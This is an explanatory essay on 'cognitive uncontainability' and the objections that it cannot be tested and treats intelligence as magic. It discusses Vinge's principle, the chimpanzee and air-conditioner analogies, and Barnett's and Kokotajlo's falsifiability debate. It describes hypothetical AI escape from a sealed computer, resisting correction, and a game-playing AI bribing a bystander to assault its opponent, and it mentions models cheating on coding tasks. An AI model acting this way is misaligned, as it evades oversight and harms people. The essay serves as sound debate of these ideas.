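# Objections to cognitive uncontainability: that it cannot be tested, and that it treats intelligence as magic

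## What cognitive uncontainability means

In AI safety, an agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot imagine or search all the strategies open to it in some domain, and so cannot sharply predict what it can and cannot do. In the strong form, the agent can also draw on facts that people lack, and they would not expect its strategy to work even if someone described it to them in advance. The idea matters to arguments about machines much smarter than humans, because a safeguard that blocks every strategy its designers thought of may fail to stop one they did not think of. Critics of those arguments say that such claims cannot be tested and that they treat intelligence as a kind of magic.

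The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gave the short definition: "we can't hold all of an agent's possibilities inside our own minds". He published it on Arbital, a website that its makers gave up in 2017. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, he wrote roughly a quarter of a million words there, mostly on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. In February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum, moved Arbital's public pages to its own site. Many of the pages are brief, some are openly unfinished, and the definitions vary slightly from one to the next.

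### Agents, domains and superintelligence

Here, an agent is anything that models the world, revises its model as it observes, prefers some outcomes to others and chooses actions by their expected consequences. In *Standard agent properties*, Yudkowsky adds that real agents are bounded, meaning they cannot evaluate every possible action and so cannot find the best one except in very simple cases. A domain is the class of problems under consideration, such as chess, home cooling or human psychology.

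Uncontainability is always relative to an observer and a domain. Yudkowsky gives the example of a top chess program playing a beginner. The beginner cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can easily contain it in the wider world, because the beginner knows it will not knock the board over.

Yudkowsky calls domains that leave more room for surprise "rich". *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich for us when its space of options is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and when its known mechanics do not let us easily rule out particular events or achievements. Chess, considered only as moves on the board, is far too large to search, but Yudkowsky counts it as not rich in *Logical game* because every player knows all of its rules. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* instead counts a problem as rich if adding computing power keeps improving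 on the best solution so far. The two tests can give different results. A long random password has an enormous space of possibilities, yet a guesser who has only the password prompt gains almost nothing by being clever.

A superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Yudkowsky's slightly stricter definition in *Superintelligent* requires the machine, in every cognitive domain, either to beat all humans by a significant margin or to play perfectly where perfect play is possible. He writes that such a machine would still have limits if physical law at all resembles the current theory of particles and forces. It would not know everything, and it could not bring about every outcome. He compares it to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

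Much of the criticism concerns the separate question of how a superintelligence might arrive. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson said he finds it hard to accept a "local explosion", also nicknamed "foom". In this scenario, a single machine, built by one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, goes within weeks from losing to one human with ordinary tools to being able to take over the world. Hanson described the mechanism in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprinted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). A small team finds a powerful new design for AI software, keeps it secret, and uses it to find further improvements until the team and its machine out-innovate or out-steal everybody else combined.

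Uncontainability does not require any of this. A superintelligence that emerged after a century of gradual progress, with many rivals of equal strength, could still have options that no human had thought of. The local explosion adds a reason to fear those options, because it removes the rivals who might notice them and respond.

### Vinge's Principle and Vingean uncertainty

The main reason for expecting a smarter agent to be uncontainable comes from a problem in writing fiction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once attempted something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reproduces Vinge's account and gives the rule Yudkowsky drew from it, that a character cannot be much smarter than the author, because the author would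 have to be that smart to know what the character would think.

Vinge's Principle is that, in domains where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard illustration, in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a weaker player could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move at every turn, she could make those moves herself and play at least as well as Deep Blue. Since she does not play that well, she cannot predict all its moves. The same is true of the people who wrote the program, who gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built something that played better chess than they did.

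The argument is sound, but it only rules out predicting every move. A beginner could still often foresee some of them, such as a forced recapture. The argument also holds only if the predictor works without machine aid, a condition Arbital puts in parentheses. A commenter there pointed out that anyone could in principle work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and arrive at its exact move. That would take absurdly long, so in practice the principle concerns what a mind can work out before the move is due.

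Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and one of the few authors outside Yudkowsky's circle to use the term, presented the reasoning as a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He first supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. His conclusion covers only precise, consistent predictions, and he allows that statistical guesses about a smarter system may do better than chance.

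Someone who cannot predict an agent's moves can still know a lot about the result. As a chess program gets stronger, a human opponent becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about dice, because a player that moved at random would be just as hard to predict but would lose. Yampolskiy notes that Deep Blue's developers did not know what it would decide on any given turn but did know that it would try to win.

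Arbital's account of Vingean uncertainty therefore explicitly rejects the view that humans are helpless before smarter minds and can know nothing about them. A passage from it that Yampolskiy quotes adds that people can draw some inferences even when they don't know the agent's goal. Someone who found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Yudkowsky also predicts that a superintelligence would win, which he could not consistently do if he held that it was simply unknowable.

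Uncontainability is a stronger claim than Vinge's Principle and does not follow from it alone. A chess player may be unable to predict which of twenty legal moves Deep Blue will choose, even though the player can see all twenty. If an agent is uncontainable, it has strategies that did not occur to the observer at all. Arbital connects the two ideas by claiming that superhuman performance in a rich domain "strongly implies" uncontainability. This is plausible because, when there are too many options to list, an agent that regularly outperforms people is probably finding some that they missed. The inference is only probable, however, and it depends on the domain being rich.

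Unpredictability also doesn't require superior intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that a program could be less competent than a human overall and still baffle people, because it searches a part of the space of options that humans handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be read this way. A surprising move alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent is smarter than the person it surprised.

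### The weak form and the strong form

In the weak form of uncontainability, people do not think of an option beforehand but can tell that it is a good one once they see it. A burglar who gets in through the skylight surprises a householder who locked only the doors, but the householder needs no new science to understand what happened.

In the strong form, people would not recognise the option as a solution even if they saw it. Yudkowsky asks what someone in the eleventh century would make of different ways to cool a house. Running cold water from a nearby river over surfaces indoors would make sense to them, even if they had not thought of it, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not. An air conditioner works because a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, so the compressed gas can shed heat outdoors and the expanding fluid can absorb heat indoors. Someone who did not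 know this, or know about the electricity that drives the compressor, would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything. They could have a complete and accurate plan for it and still rate it below the river water.

Strong uncontainability, on Yudkowsky's definition, requires that the observer be unable to recognize the solution in advance, but humans may still be able to understand it later. The observer who felt the cold air would soon agree that the machine worked, and with enough teaching might come to see why. The definition also requires that the observer be missing a fact about the world. A beginner at chess who sees a grandmaster give away a queen may mistake a winning move for a blunder, and to the beginner this would feel much like the strong form. It isn't the strong form, because the beginner knows every relevant rule and has only failed to calculate far enough.

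The strong form also affects estimates of what an agent could achieve. According to Arbital, if people do not know all the rules of a domain, they may be unable to set any low upper bound on the agent's success. Much of the suspicion that uncontainability lets people imagine anything concerns this point.

Yudkowsky himself brought the word "magic" into the discussion. In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, the creator of the Keras machine learning library, complained that believers in an intelligence explosion credit intelligence with "almost supernatural capabilities". Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this was a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee. He then repeated the air-conditioner example with an observer from 1517. He said the fancy term for the gap was "strong cognitive uncontainability" and the metaphorical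 term was "magic", and added that nobody in 2017 had done anything supernatural.

### Where an agent can be contained

No agent is uncontainable in every domain. In tic-tac-toe, a human who knows the basic strategies can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. The game is small enough for people to search completely, so there is nothing left to discover.

This holds only for the game as a piece of mathematics. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "logical game" for a thought experiment in which the universe consists only of the board and two players, and the rules of the game are the laws of physics. A real game of tic-tac-toe takes place in a room. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that badly wanted to win might switch its own transistors so that they act as a radio, get onto the internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent in the face. Arbital's *Almost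 all real-world domains are rich* gives a longer list of such tactics for chess, including annoying, drugging or shooting the opponent, and moving the pieces while they look away.

Arbital generalizes from such cases, claiming that humans should assign at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable to any superintelligence with more options than a machine that can only report whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. Arbital gives no calculation for the figure and describes the text as work in progress. The wording also counts a domain as rich if it "could" be rich so far as anyone knows, so human ignorance about a domain becomes a reason to expect surprises in it. In the notes, Arbital concedes that a pebble thrown on Earth exerts a pull on the Moon that looks useless to an AI, which presumably could not single out any effect of the pull to control. Things in the real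 world may therefore all be connected without every connection giving an AI a means of control.

Arbital's treatment of the strong form presents it as a claim to judge domain by domain, and lists arguments on both sides that Yampolskiy quotes at length. One argument in favour is that some domains are rich, such as human psychology, which is complicated and only partly understood. The tricks that people have found for exploiting it often came as a surprise. Another is that people in earlier centuries could not have foreseen the methods of later ones. One argument against is that people already know some domains well. Yudkowsky's example is chemistry, whose rules are precise enough to give confidence that no mind could turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The last argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that humans see no sign of alien civilisations in so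 large and old a universe. If physics allowed travel faster than light, that absence would be harder to explain, which is weak evidence that even the most capable agents cannot do it.

Critics raise three objections. The first is that nobody can test a claim about strategies humans cannot foresee. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's wider case for catastrophe. The second is that physical law, missing information and diminishing returns to thought limit what any mind can do. The third, which Hanson has argued for longest, is that the danger depends on one agent pulling far ahead of everyone else, whereas the ability to innovate is spread across a whole economy. Few of these critics use the term "cognitive uncontainability". Hanson, Chollet and Barnett et al. were attacking related claims about sudden takeovers, general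 intelligence and the motives of AI systems, so their arguments apply to uncontainability only where it shares a premise with those claims.

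## Why defenders expect strategies we would not recognise

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, argued against the idea that a machine slightly smarter than people would design a smarter successor, which would design a smarter one still, until humans were far behind. His remark about "almost supernatural capabilities" was part of a longer complaint that believers in this idea treat intelligence as a "superpower". A very clever person, he argued, does not gain proportionally more power over their circumstances, because most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools, science and other people. Yudkowsky brought the term "uncontainability" into the debate in his reply to the essay, which had not discussed it.

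In that reply, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky aimed only to judge whether Chollet's arguments were valid, not to make the full case for an intelligence explosion. He accepted the word "superpower" and thought many people would call intelligence the human superpower whatever they believed about AI. But he objected to "supernatural", because a strategy that looks like magic may simply depend on a law the observer does not know.

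This is a good defence of the concept, because real strategies have had the property that Yudkowsky describes, but it gives much less support to any particular prediction. Suppose someone claims that an AI could escape from a sealed computer and, when asked how, answers that an air conditioner would have baffled people in the sixteenth century. That answer gives no reason to think this computer has a way out. Critics therefore still make the charge of magical thinking. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that "AI is not magic" and that people with engineering experience can study what it can and cannot do. Yudkowsky would agree that AI is not magic, but he doubts that people can learn from today's systems what a much smarter one would find to do, and he has two arguments for expecting surprises.

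### The argument from earlier centuries

The first argument is an induction from history. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's version, in which people of the tenth century could not contain the twentieth. The air conditioner is one example, and the same holds for many other pairs of dates. Arbital then asks why anyone should think ours is "the first generation to have the real true laws of the universe". If it is not, some strategies depend on facts that nobody now knows, and a sufficiently capable agent might find them.

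A strategy can be unrecognisable even to experts from twenty years earlier, let alone a thousand. A physicist in 1926 did not know about the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, or nuclear fission, which was discovered at the end of 1938. If shown an accurate drawing of the Hiroshima bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of uranium into another, that physicist would have had little reason to expect the collision to cause an explosion.

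The induction is weaker for physics than for biology and psychology. People today have a precise, tested theory of ordinary matter, which people in the tenth century lacked, so past ignorance of physics is a poor guide to how much useful physics remains undiscovered. Known laws leave far more unexplained in biology and psychology. A new generalisation about how people respond to a certain kind of message would satisfy Yudkowsky's definition, which does not require new fundamental physics.

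A more serious difficulty is that people in the tenth and twentieth centuries had the same brains, so the later people got further because they inherited more, not because they were better at thinking. Arbital mentions the equal brains as though they strengthened the argument, on the grounds that if equal brains can end up so far apart, a better brain should get further still.

For some three and a half thousand years, people with modern brains wanted cold but had no machine to make it. Physics World's *Between the lines* (2015) mentions an icehouse that the ruler Zimri-Lim ordered in the 18th century BC. According to a history at Colby College, the first refrigerator was designed in 1805, and the physician John Gorrie built a machine in 1844 to cool the air for yellow fever patients. Later engineers tried ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide as refrigerants before settling on Freon.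 The air conditioner is good evidence that a gap in knowledge can make a strategy unrecognisable. To extend this to a gap in intelligence, defenders need the further premise that greater intelligence can replace centuries of trial and error.

### Whether better thinking can replace time and experiment

Defenders reply that it can stand in for a large part of them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begin with speed. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, they note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in sequence to match each firing of a neuron, it could still do human-style thinking 10,000 times faster. The calculation illustrates what physics permits and does not predict how fast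 any actual AI will reason.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* concedes that thinking faster is not the same as discovering faster. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the store and back and one hour spent choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, but no car can cut it below the hour spent choosing groceries.

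In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who had to use ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. For that to happen, everything that does not speed up must fit into about 2 percent of the original schedule. Over the five centuries from 1517 to 2017, 2 percent is ten years. If unavoidable waiting took up a fifth of the time instead, the same fast thinkers would need about a century.

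Much depends on how much of the waiting is unavoidable. Defenders argue that good thinking reduces both the need for experiments and the time between them. A better reasoner may notice that old data already contain the answer. It may run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and work out what they show together, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people already behave this way when tests are expensive. Software engineers try things and fix what breaks, whereas the builders of a space probe think for years and equip it with instruments they can redirect from Earth.

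Their main historical example is Einstein. The eclipse photographs of 1919 tested general relativity on new data, but careful thinkers already had reason to accept the theory, because it gave the correct drift in Mercury's orbit and Newton's did not. The example is fair, but while Einstein's reasoning made the next observation less necessary, it relied on the observations by generations of astronomers that had revealed the drift. A brilliant tenth-century thinker who wanted to cool a house would have had a few clues, since anyone with wet skin can feel the wind chill it. But nobody had a thermometer, and it is hard to see how reasoning alone would have supplied the missing measurements.

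The Human Genome Project, their other case, also supports both sides. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. Clever people did find the bottleneck and ease it, but the project still took thirteen years.

Some sceptics accept much of this. In an interview that AI Podcast Clips published as *François Chollet*, Chollet said that any problem-solving process can be accelerated, though he expects some other part of the system to become the bottleneck. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with Chollet that the individuals who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone, but he thought that a simulated population of average people would speed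 up science if it were larger and faster than ours. In a discussion in the newsletter Understanding AI, the more sceptical speaker agreed that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than a human team, but added that somebody would still have to build and test it.

The two sides still disagree about how much experience thought can replace, and neither has measured it. Yudkowsky is right that "some experience is necessary" does not imply "so much is necessary that it slows things down a lot". But the fact that thought can replace some experiments does not show that it can replace most of them. Defenders may not need it to replace most. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. The example of the physicist of 1926 shows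 that much less than a century of progress can be enough to make a strategy unrecognisable. However, physicists who followed the work year by year were not baffled by the bomb in 1945, so fast progress produces unrecognisable strategies mainly for people who cannot see it or cannot keep up.

### The chimpanzee comparison

Yudkowsky's second argument compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains differ from ours. The two species share about 95 percent of their genetic material, yet humans have options that chimpanzees cannot imagine and would not recognise if they saw them. We would not expect chimpanzees to invent the air conditioner even if they were left alone for another ten thousand years. There is no known reason to think the human brain is the best possible one, so a machine as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond chimpanzees might have options that we could not imagine or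 recognise.

Yudkowsky also uses the comparison to test sceptical arguments. Some people argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that no machine could think as humans do. The usual reply is to ask why the argument does not rule out humans as well. Yudkowsky similarly asks anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence whether their argument also implies that humans could not be far more capable than chimpanzees.

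Several of Chollet's claims fail. He wrote that a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them, but human ancestors evolved better brains anyway. He wrote that any mind is limited by its surroundings, which is equally true of chimpanzees. He also claimed that software is only one cog in a larger economy. Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary sceptic who says that a chimpanzee is only one cog in the ecology, and that no "superchimp" could outgrow the current supply of chimp food.

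The test identifies arguments that prove too much, but it does not refute a sceptic who can explain why the step above humans would differ from the step below. For instance, physical limits might start to restrict what more intelligence can achieve, or each increase in intelligence might bring a smaller gain. A failed argument may also still have a true conclusion, as Yudkowsky acknowledges at the start of his reply.

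The comparison with chimpanzees is also an imperfect fit for the strong form of uncontainability, which concerns an observer who hears the strategy in advance and does not expect it to work. Nobody can describe a strategy to a chimpanzee. Humans can read, calculate, and check a long argument one step at a time, and they can pass the unfinished part to someone else. Chimpanzees may fail to recognise human strategies because they lack those abilities, in which case humans have already crossed the threshold that matters. There may be another threshold higher up, but we cannot tell from a single example.

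Researchers also disagree about what separated humans from other apes. An article on OUPblog attributes the difference to cognition, "what we can do inside our minds", and treats human culture as the result. It gives tool use little weight because even crows make tools. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that natural selection favoured the capacity for culture directly, rather than producing it as a by-product of intelligence. He also thinks genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years.

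If the first account is right, the chimpanzee case gives defenders an example of a large capability gap that comes from a difference in minds, which the air conditioner case did not. If Henrich is right, much of the gap comes from an ability to inherit knowledge, so the chimpanzee case is more like the air conditioner case. The timing gives his view some support. Homo sapiens has existed for roughly 200,000 years and has farmed for about 12,000. For most of that time, people with brains much like ours made nothing as baffling as an air conditioner.

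Yudkowsky makes an evolutionary argument for the other side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Hominid brains grew over the last few million years, and he infers that additional brain tissue became increasingly useful as the neural "software" improved. Henrich's account can explain the same growth, because a larger stock of skills to learn would also favour larger brains. But defenders do not have to win this dispute. A machine might surpass humans at inheriting knowledge as well, since it could copy what it has learned, while every human child starts from nothing. That reply is plausible, but it rests more on copying and speed than on cleverness, so it brings back the question of how long experiments take.

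### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Yudkowsky argues that people should expect unrecognisable strategies in some domains but not in others. Yampolskiy makes a broader claim. He treats "Cognitive Uncontainability" as another name for unpredictability, which he presents as an impossibility result. He concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, although people can still make AI safer.

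An AI can be unpredictable and still containable in Yudkowsky's sense, as a simple example from *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows. An AI chooses between two decisions, and an observer sees everything it does in one setting. Two different models of the world would explain that behaviour equally well. When someone changes the setting by fixing one variable, the two models lead to different decisions, so the observer cannot tell which the AI will make. The AI is unpredictable without being any smarter than the observer, and it is containable because the observer can see both options.

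In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) marked Yampolskiy's earlier proof as not rigorous and noted that it depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. They also asked how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough, which is the question that matters for safety. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer it by appealing to Vingean uncertainty, in which the outcome can be predictable even when the moves are not. A designer who knew that an AI would bring about a good outcome would not need to know the steps, so unpredictable actions do not imply that safe AI is impossible.

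Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. His survey with Brcic uses the theorem to support a separate result, which it calls "uncontainability", that it is impossible to recognise a superintelligence's harmful intent in time. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge answered a similar argument in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. They pointed out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers need to know about the particular program they are working on, and they routinely predict some of what such programs will do.

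## The objection that the claim cannot be tested

Critics complain that cognitive uncontainability cannot be checked the way a prediction about a particular program can, by running the program and seeing whether the prediction was right. If someone claims that a machine has strategies people cannot imagine, it is hard to name an observation that would prove them wrong.

### Popper's criterion and claims of existence

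The complaint goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He admired general relativity because the eclipse photographs of 1919 could have contradicted it. He distrusted Alfred Adler's psychology, which could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one.

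Popper concluded that a bare claim of existence, with no limit on where or when to look, is not falsifiable. Finding one black swan proves the claim "there is a black swan", but a failed search never refutes it, because the swan might be somewhere nobody has looked. By contrast, a single black swan refutes the general law "all swans are white", though no number of white swans proves it.

"There is a strategy you cannot imagine" is an existence claim, and it is even harder to refute than the claim that a black swan exists. People looking for a black swan would recognize one, but people looking for a strategy they cannot imagine will not find it, so a believer would expect their search to fail. In the strong form of uncontainability, they would also reject the strategy if somebody described it to them, so even unanimous agreement among experts that a plan would fail is only weak evidence against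 the claim.

A failed search can still be weak evidence. Its strength is given by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is on one hypothesis than on another. Suppose security testers look for a way out of a sealed computer and have a 50 percent chance of finding one if it exists. Finding nothing is then twice as probable if there is no way out as if there is one, so the ratio is 2. If they had only a 1 percent chance, the ratio would be about 1.01, and they would learn almost nothing. An uncontainable agent's strategies are, by definition, ones that people have a poor chance of finding, so searches by people will tend to have ratios near 1, though searches by other AI systems might do better.

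None of this makes the claim false. Popper's criterion separates science from non-science, not true claims from false ones. For example, someone in the eleventh century could have claimed that no machine could cool a house if a builder would dismiss it on sight. That claim was falsifiable, and the invention of the air conditioner showed that it was false.

Narrowing a claim that something exists can also make it testable. For example, the claim that an agent has an unforeseen way to beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe is easy to refute. A theory can narrow the search too. In the early 1920s, element 72 was still missing from the periodic table, and Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implied that it would resemble zirconium. Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy looked for it in zirconium ores and found it. If they had found nothing, that would have been some evidence against Bohr's theory. Yudkowsky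 names domains where he expects surprises, such as human psychology, but that is a much less specific place to look than zirconium ores.

### Barnett's complaint about missing predictions

In 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy that argued for shutting down the development of the most advanced AI. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied that MIRI's staff rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe they expect, so their theories appear unfalsifiable. He understood several of them to put the chance of human extinction this century above 80 percent unless the world pauses AI development, while his own estimate was below 20 percent. He argued that anyone whose model of the world justifies such confidence should be able to use it to predict something checkable in the meantime, and he knew of no major prediction of this kind that MIRI had got right in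 twenty years.

Barnett was attacking a whole story about extinction. Uncontainability is only one part of that story, and he did not mention it. He did not dispute that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. His objection applies to uncontainability when someone uses it to support a confident forecast.

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answered that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out that reverses the usual pattern in forecasting. Others in the discussion gave examples where the endpoint is easier to predict. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is one in 2 to the power 60, or about one in a billion billion. Others pointed to Vingean uncertainty, using the chess program Stockfish as an example.

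Barnett accepted that such cases exist, but said that chemists can predict where a reaction will settle because they have strong evidence and theory about equilibrium. He had seen no comparable argument about the world after advanced AI. He added that the chess comparison assumes a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the AI wants to win, while leaving open what winning would consist of. These are fair demands, because physicists have measured half-lives on enormous numbers of atoms and nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

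Another participant took a position between the two, and it seems right to me to apply it more widely. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where it should appear in the sky next week.

If we know where a process will end, we usually know something about what will happen on the way. For uncontainability, the closest we have to such knowledge is a trend. If superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability, as Arbital claims, then experts should anticipate fewer of the best strategies as AI systems improve there. If experts kept anticipating nearly all of them, that would be evidence against the claim long before anyone built a superintelligence.

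### The charge of theology

In November 2025, Barnett returned to the subject in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founders at the AI company Mechanize. They called the book's method "more theology than science" because Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings" and offer no way to check the results. Barnett and his colleagues were not just calling the method wrong or religious-sounding. They would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, because that belief starts from observation, however badly people interpret it.

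Barnett and colleagues mainly target Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that AIs trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they ask for testable predictions about earlier systems and call a theory without them "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares do list misbehaviour by existing models, such as cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot's antisemitic outbursts. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are very human failings, and so fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives.

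They also attack the argument that an AI's friendliness reveals little about its motives because its makers trained it to be friendly. By that reasoning, they write, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone.

Most of this doesn't count against uncontainability, because what an agent can do is separate from what it wants. A thoroughly kind AI could still have strategies that nobody had thought of. It would be absurd to suspect the coworker who bakes cookies for the office of planning a murder, but nobody doubts that the coworker could poison them. Similarly, years of friendly chatbots provide some evidence about motives but very little about the limits of ability.

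The remark about ultrapowerful beings carries over only partly. Claims about what a superintelligence could do concern something nobody has observed. But uncontainability is relative to an observer and a domain, and existing programs outplay people in some domains. The theory can therefore also yield predictions about these programs.

What Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between "before" and "after" also carries over. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried, so every safeguard must already work. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap. Uncontainability would be one reason for such a gap, and would also mean that no test on a weaker system could settle the matter.

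Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They expect AIs to pass through many intermediate stages, as humans would if genetic engineers made each generation a little smarter, and they expect people to notice and correct problems along the way. If they are right, an AI would surprise people in small ways before it could surprise them in the ways that mattered most. This is a good reply to anyone who says that no evidence could arrive in time. It is less reassuring, because people learn mainly about one strategy from each surprise and may remain unprepared for others.

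A published reply to the essay added that no current AI could survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying to destroy them. If that is right, the absence of such attempts is about equally probable whether or not later systems will be dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. However, when defenders set aside present behaviour as uninformative, they have less evidence to cite for their own claim.

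### Whether a theory is testable only against a rival

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, thinks the critics misuse the idea of falsifiability. In his view, a theory is testable or untestable only in comparison with a rival. His example comes from a popular cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. If one person predicts that the fire will grow and kill the dog, and another predicts that it will go out, the next few minutes will show who is right. A third person might agree that the fire will grow but think the dog will somehow survive. Nothing before the end can decide between the first and third predictions, so each is as untestable as the other.

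Kokotajlo argued that people worried about AI did make risky predictions, relative to the many who thought human-level AI would not arrive in their lifetimes. A critic replied that these predictions were not unique to MIRI, since the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made similar ones. The critic added that some of MIRI's more distinctive views, such as its emphasis on clever algorithms over computing power, have aged badly. Kokotajlo answered that better algorithms account for roughly half of recent progress.

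Martin Randall, another participant, objected that falsifiability is not symmetric. He compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he will not. If Jesus came tomorrow, that would confirm the first theory and refute the second, but his not having come by any given date would refute neither. Randall also gave the example of a theory that allows the sky to be green or not green, which no colour of sky can contradict.

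Kokotajlo replied that anyone who expects a second coming must give some small probability to its happening tomorrow, so each day without it is slight evidence against the belief, and enough such days would amount to a refutation. He also noted that a strict standard would rule out respectable science. Leading theories of cosmology allow a tiny probability of almost any experience, so no observation contradicts them outright. Randall thought he and Kokotajlo were partly arguing about a word. He kept the usual definition, under which a test could contradict the theory, and preferred to call two theories that make the same predictions "indistinguishable". He said cosmologists assume in the background that their observations are not freak accidents.

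Randall is right about the logic, and his point applies closely to uncontainability. "This agent may have strategies we have not thought of" is compatible with the agent surprising us or not, whereas a surprise would refute "we have thought of everything". Defenders can use Kokotajlo's reply to answer the objection, but they have to say how probable their "may" is.

Suppose a defender thinks each new system that outperforms people in a rich domain has a one-in-three chance of showing experts a strategy none of them had considered, while a sceptic puts the chance at one in a hundred. If ten such systems appeared and none revealed such a strategy, the probability of that result would be about 1.7 percent (two-thirds to the tenth power) on the defender's estimate and about 90 percent on the sceptic's. The likelihood ratio would be about 52 in the sceptic's favour. This calculation assumes that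 the ten systems are independent, which is not quite true of systems built by similar methods, but it shows that evidence can count against a claim about hidden options.

The same reasoning limits what defenders may count as support. If finding a surprising strategy would raise someone's confidence in uncontainability, then finding none after a proper search must lower it. Suppose someone starts at 50 percent, and expects a surprise with a probability of 60 percent if the claim is true and 20 percent if it is false. A surprise raises their confidence to 75 percent, and no surprise lowers it to about 33 percent. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two average 50 percent, so they cannot expect the search to raise their confidence on average.

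Other participants thought that the argument treated two kinds of untestable claim as one. A claim that no observation could ever bear on is in some sense empty, but a claim whose test is slow, dangerous or impossible to arrange today is merely hard to check. They were suspicious only of claims that are hard to check yet held with high confidence. One of them added that people who warn about AI start out not knowing how such systems will work, so it is not strange that they make few detailed predictions.

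Uncontainability is hard to check, but in principle someone could build the agent, let it act, and see whether its strategies surprised people. On this view, ignorance of an agent's options supports fairly well the claim that it might have unforeseen ones and that engineers should leave a margin for them. A defender who says that the agent will certainly find a way out of a particular computer also needs evidence about that computer.

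### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

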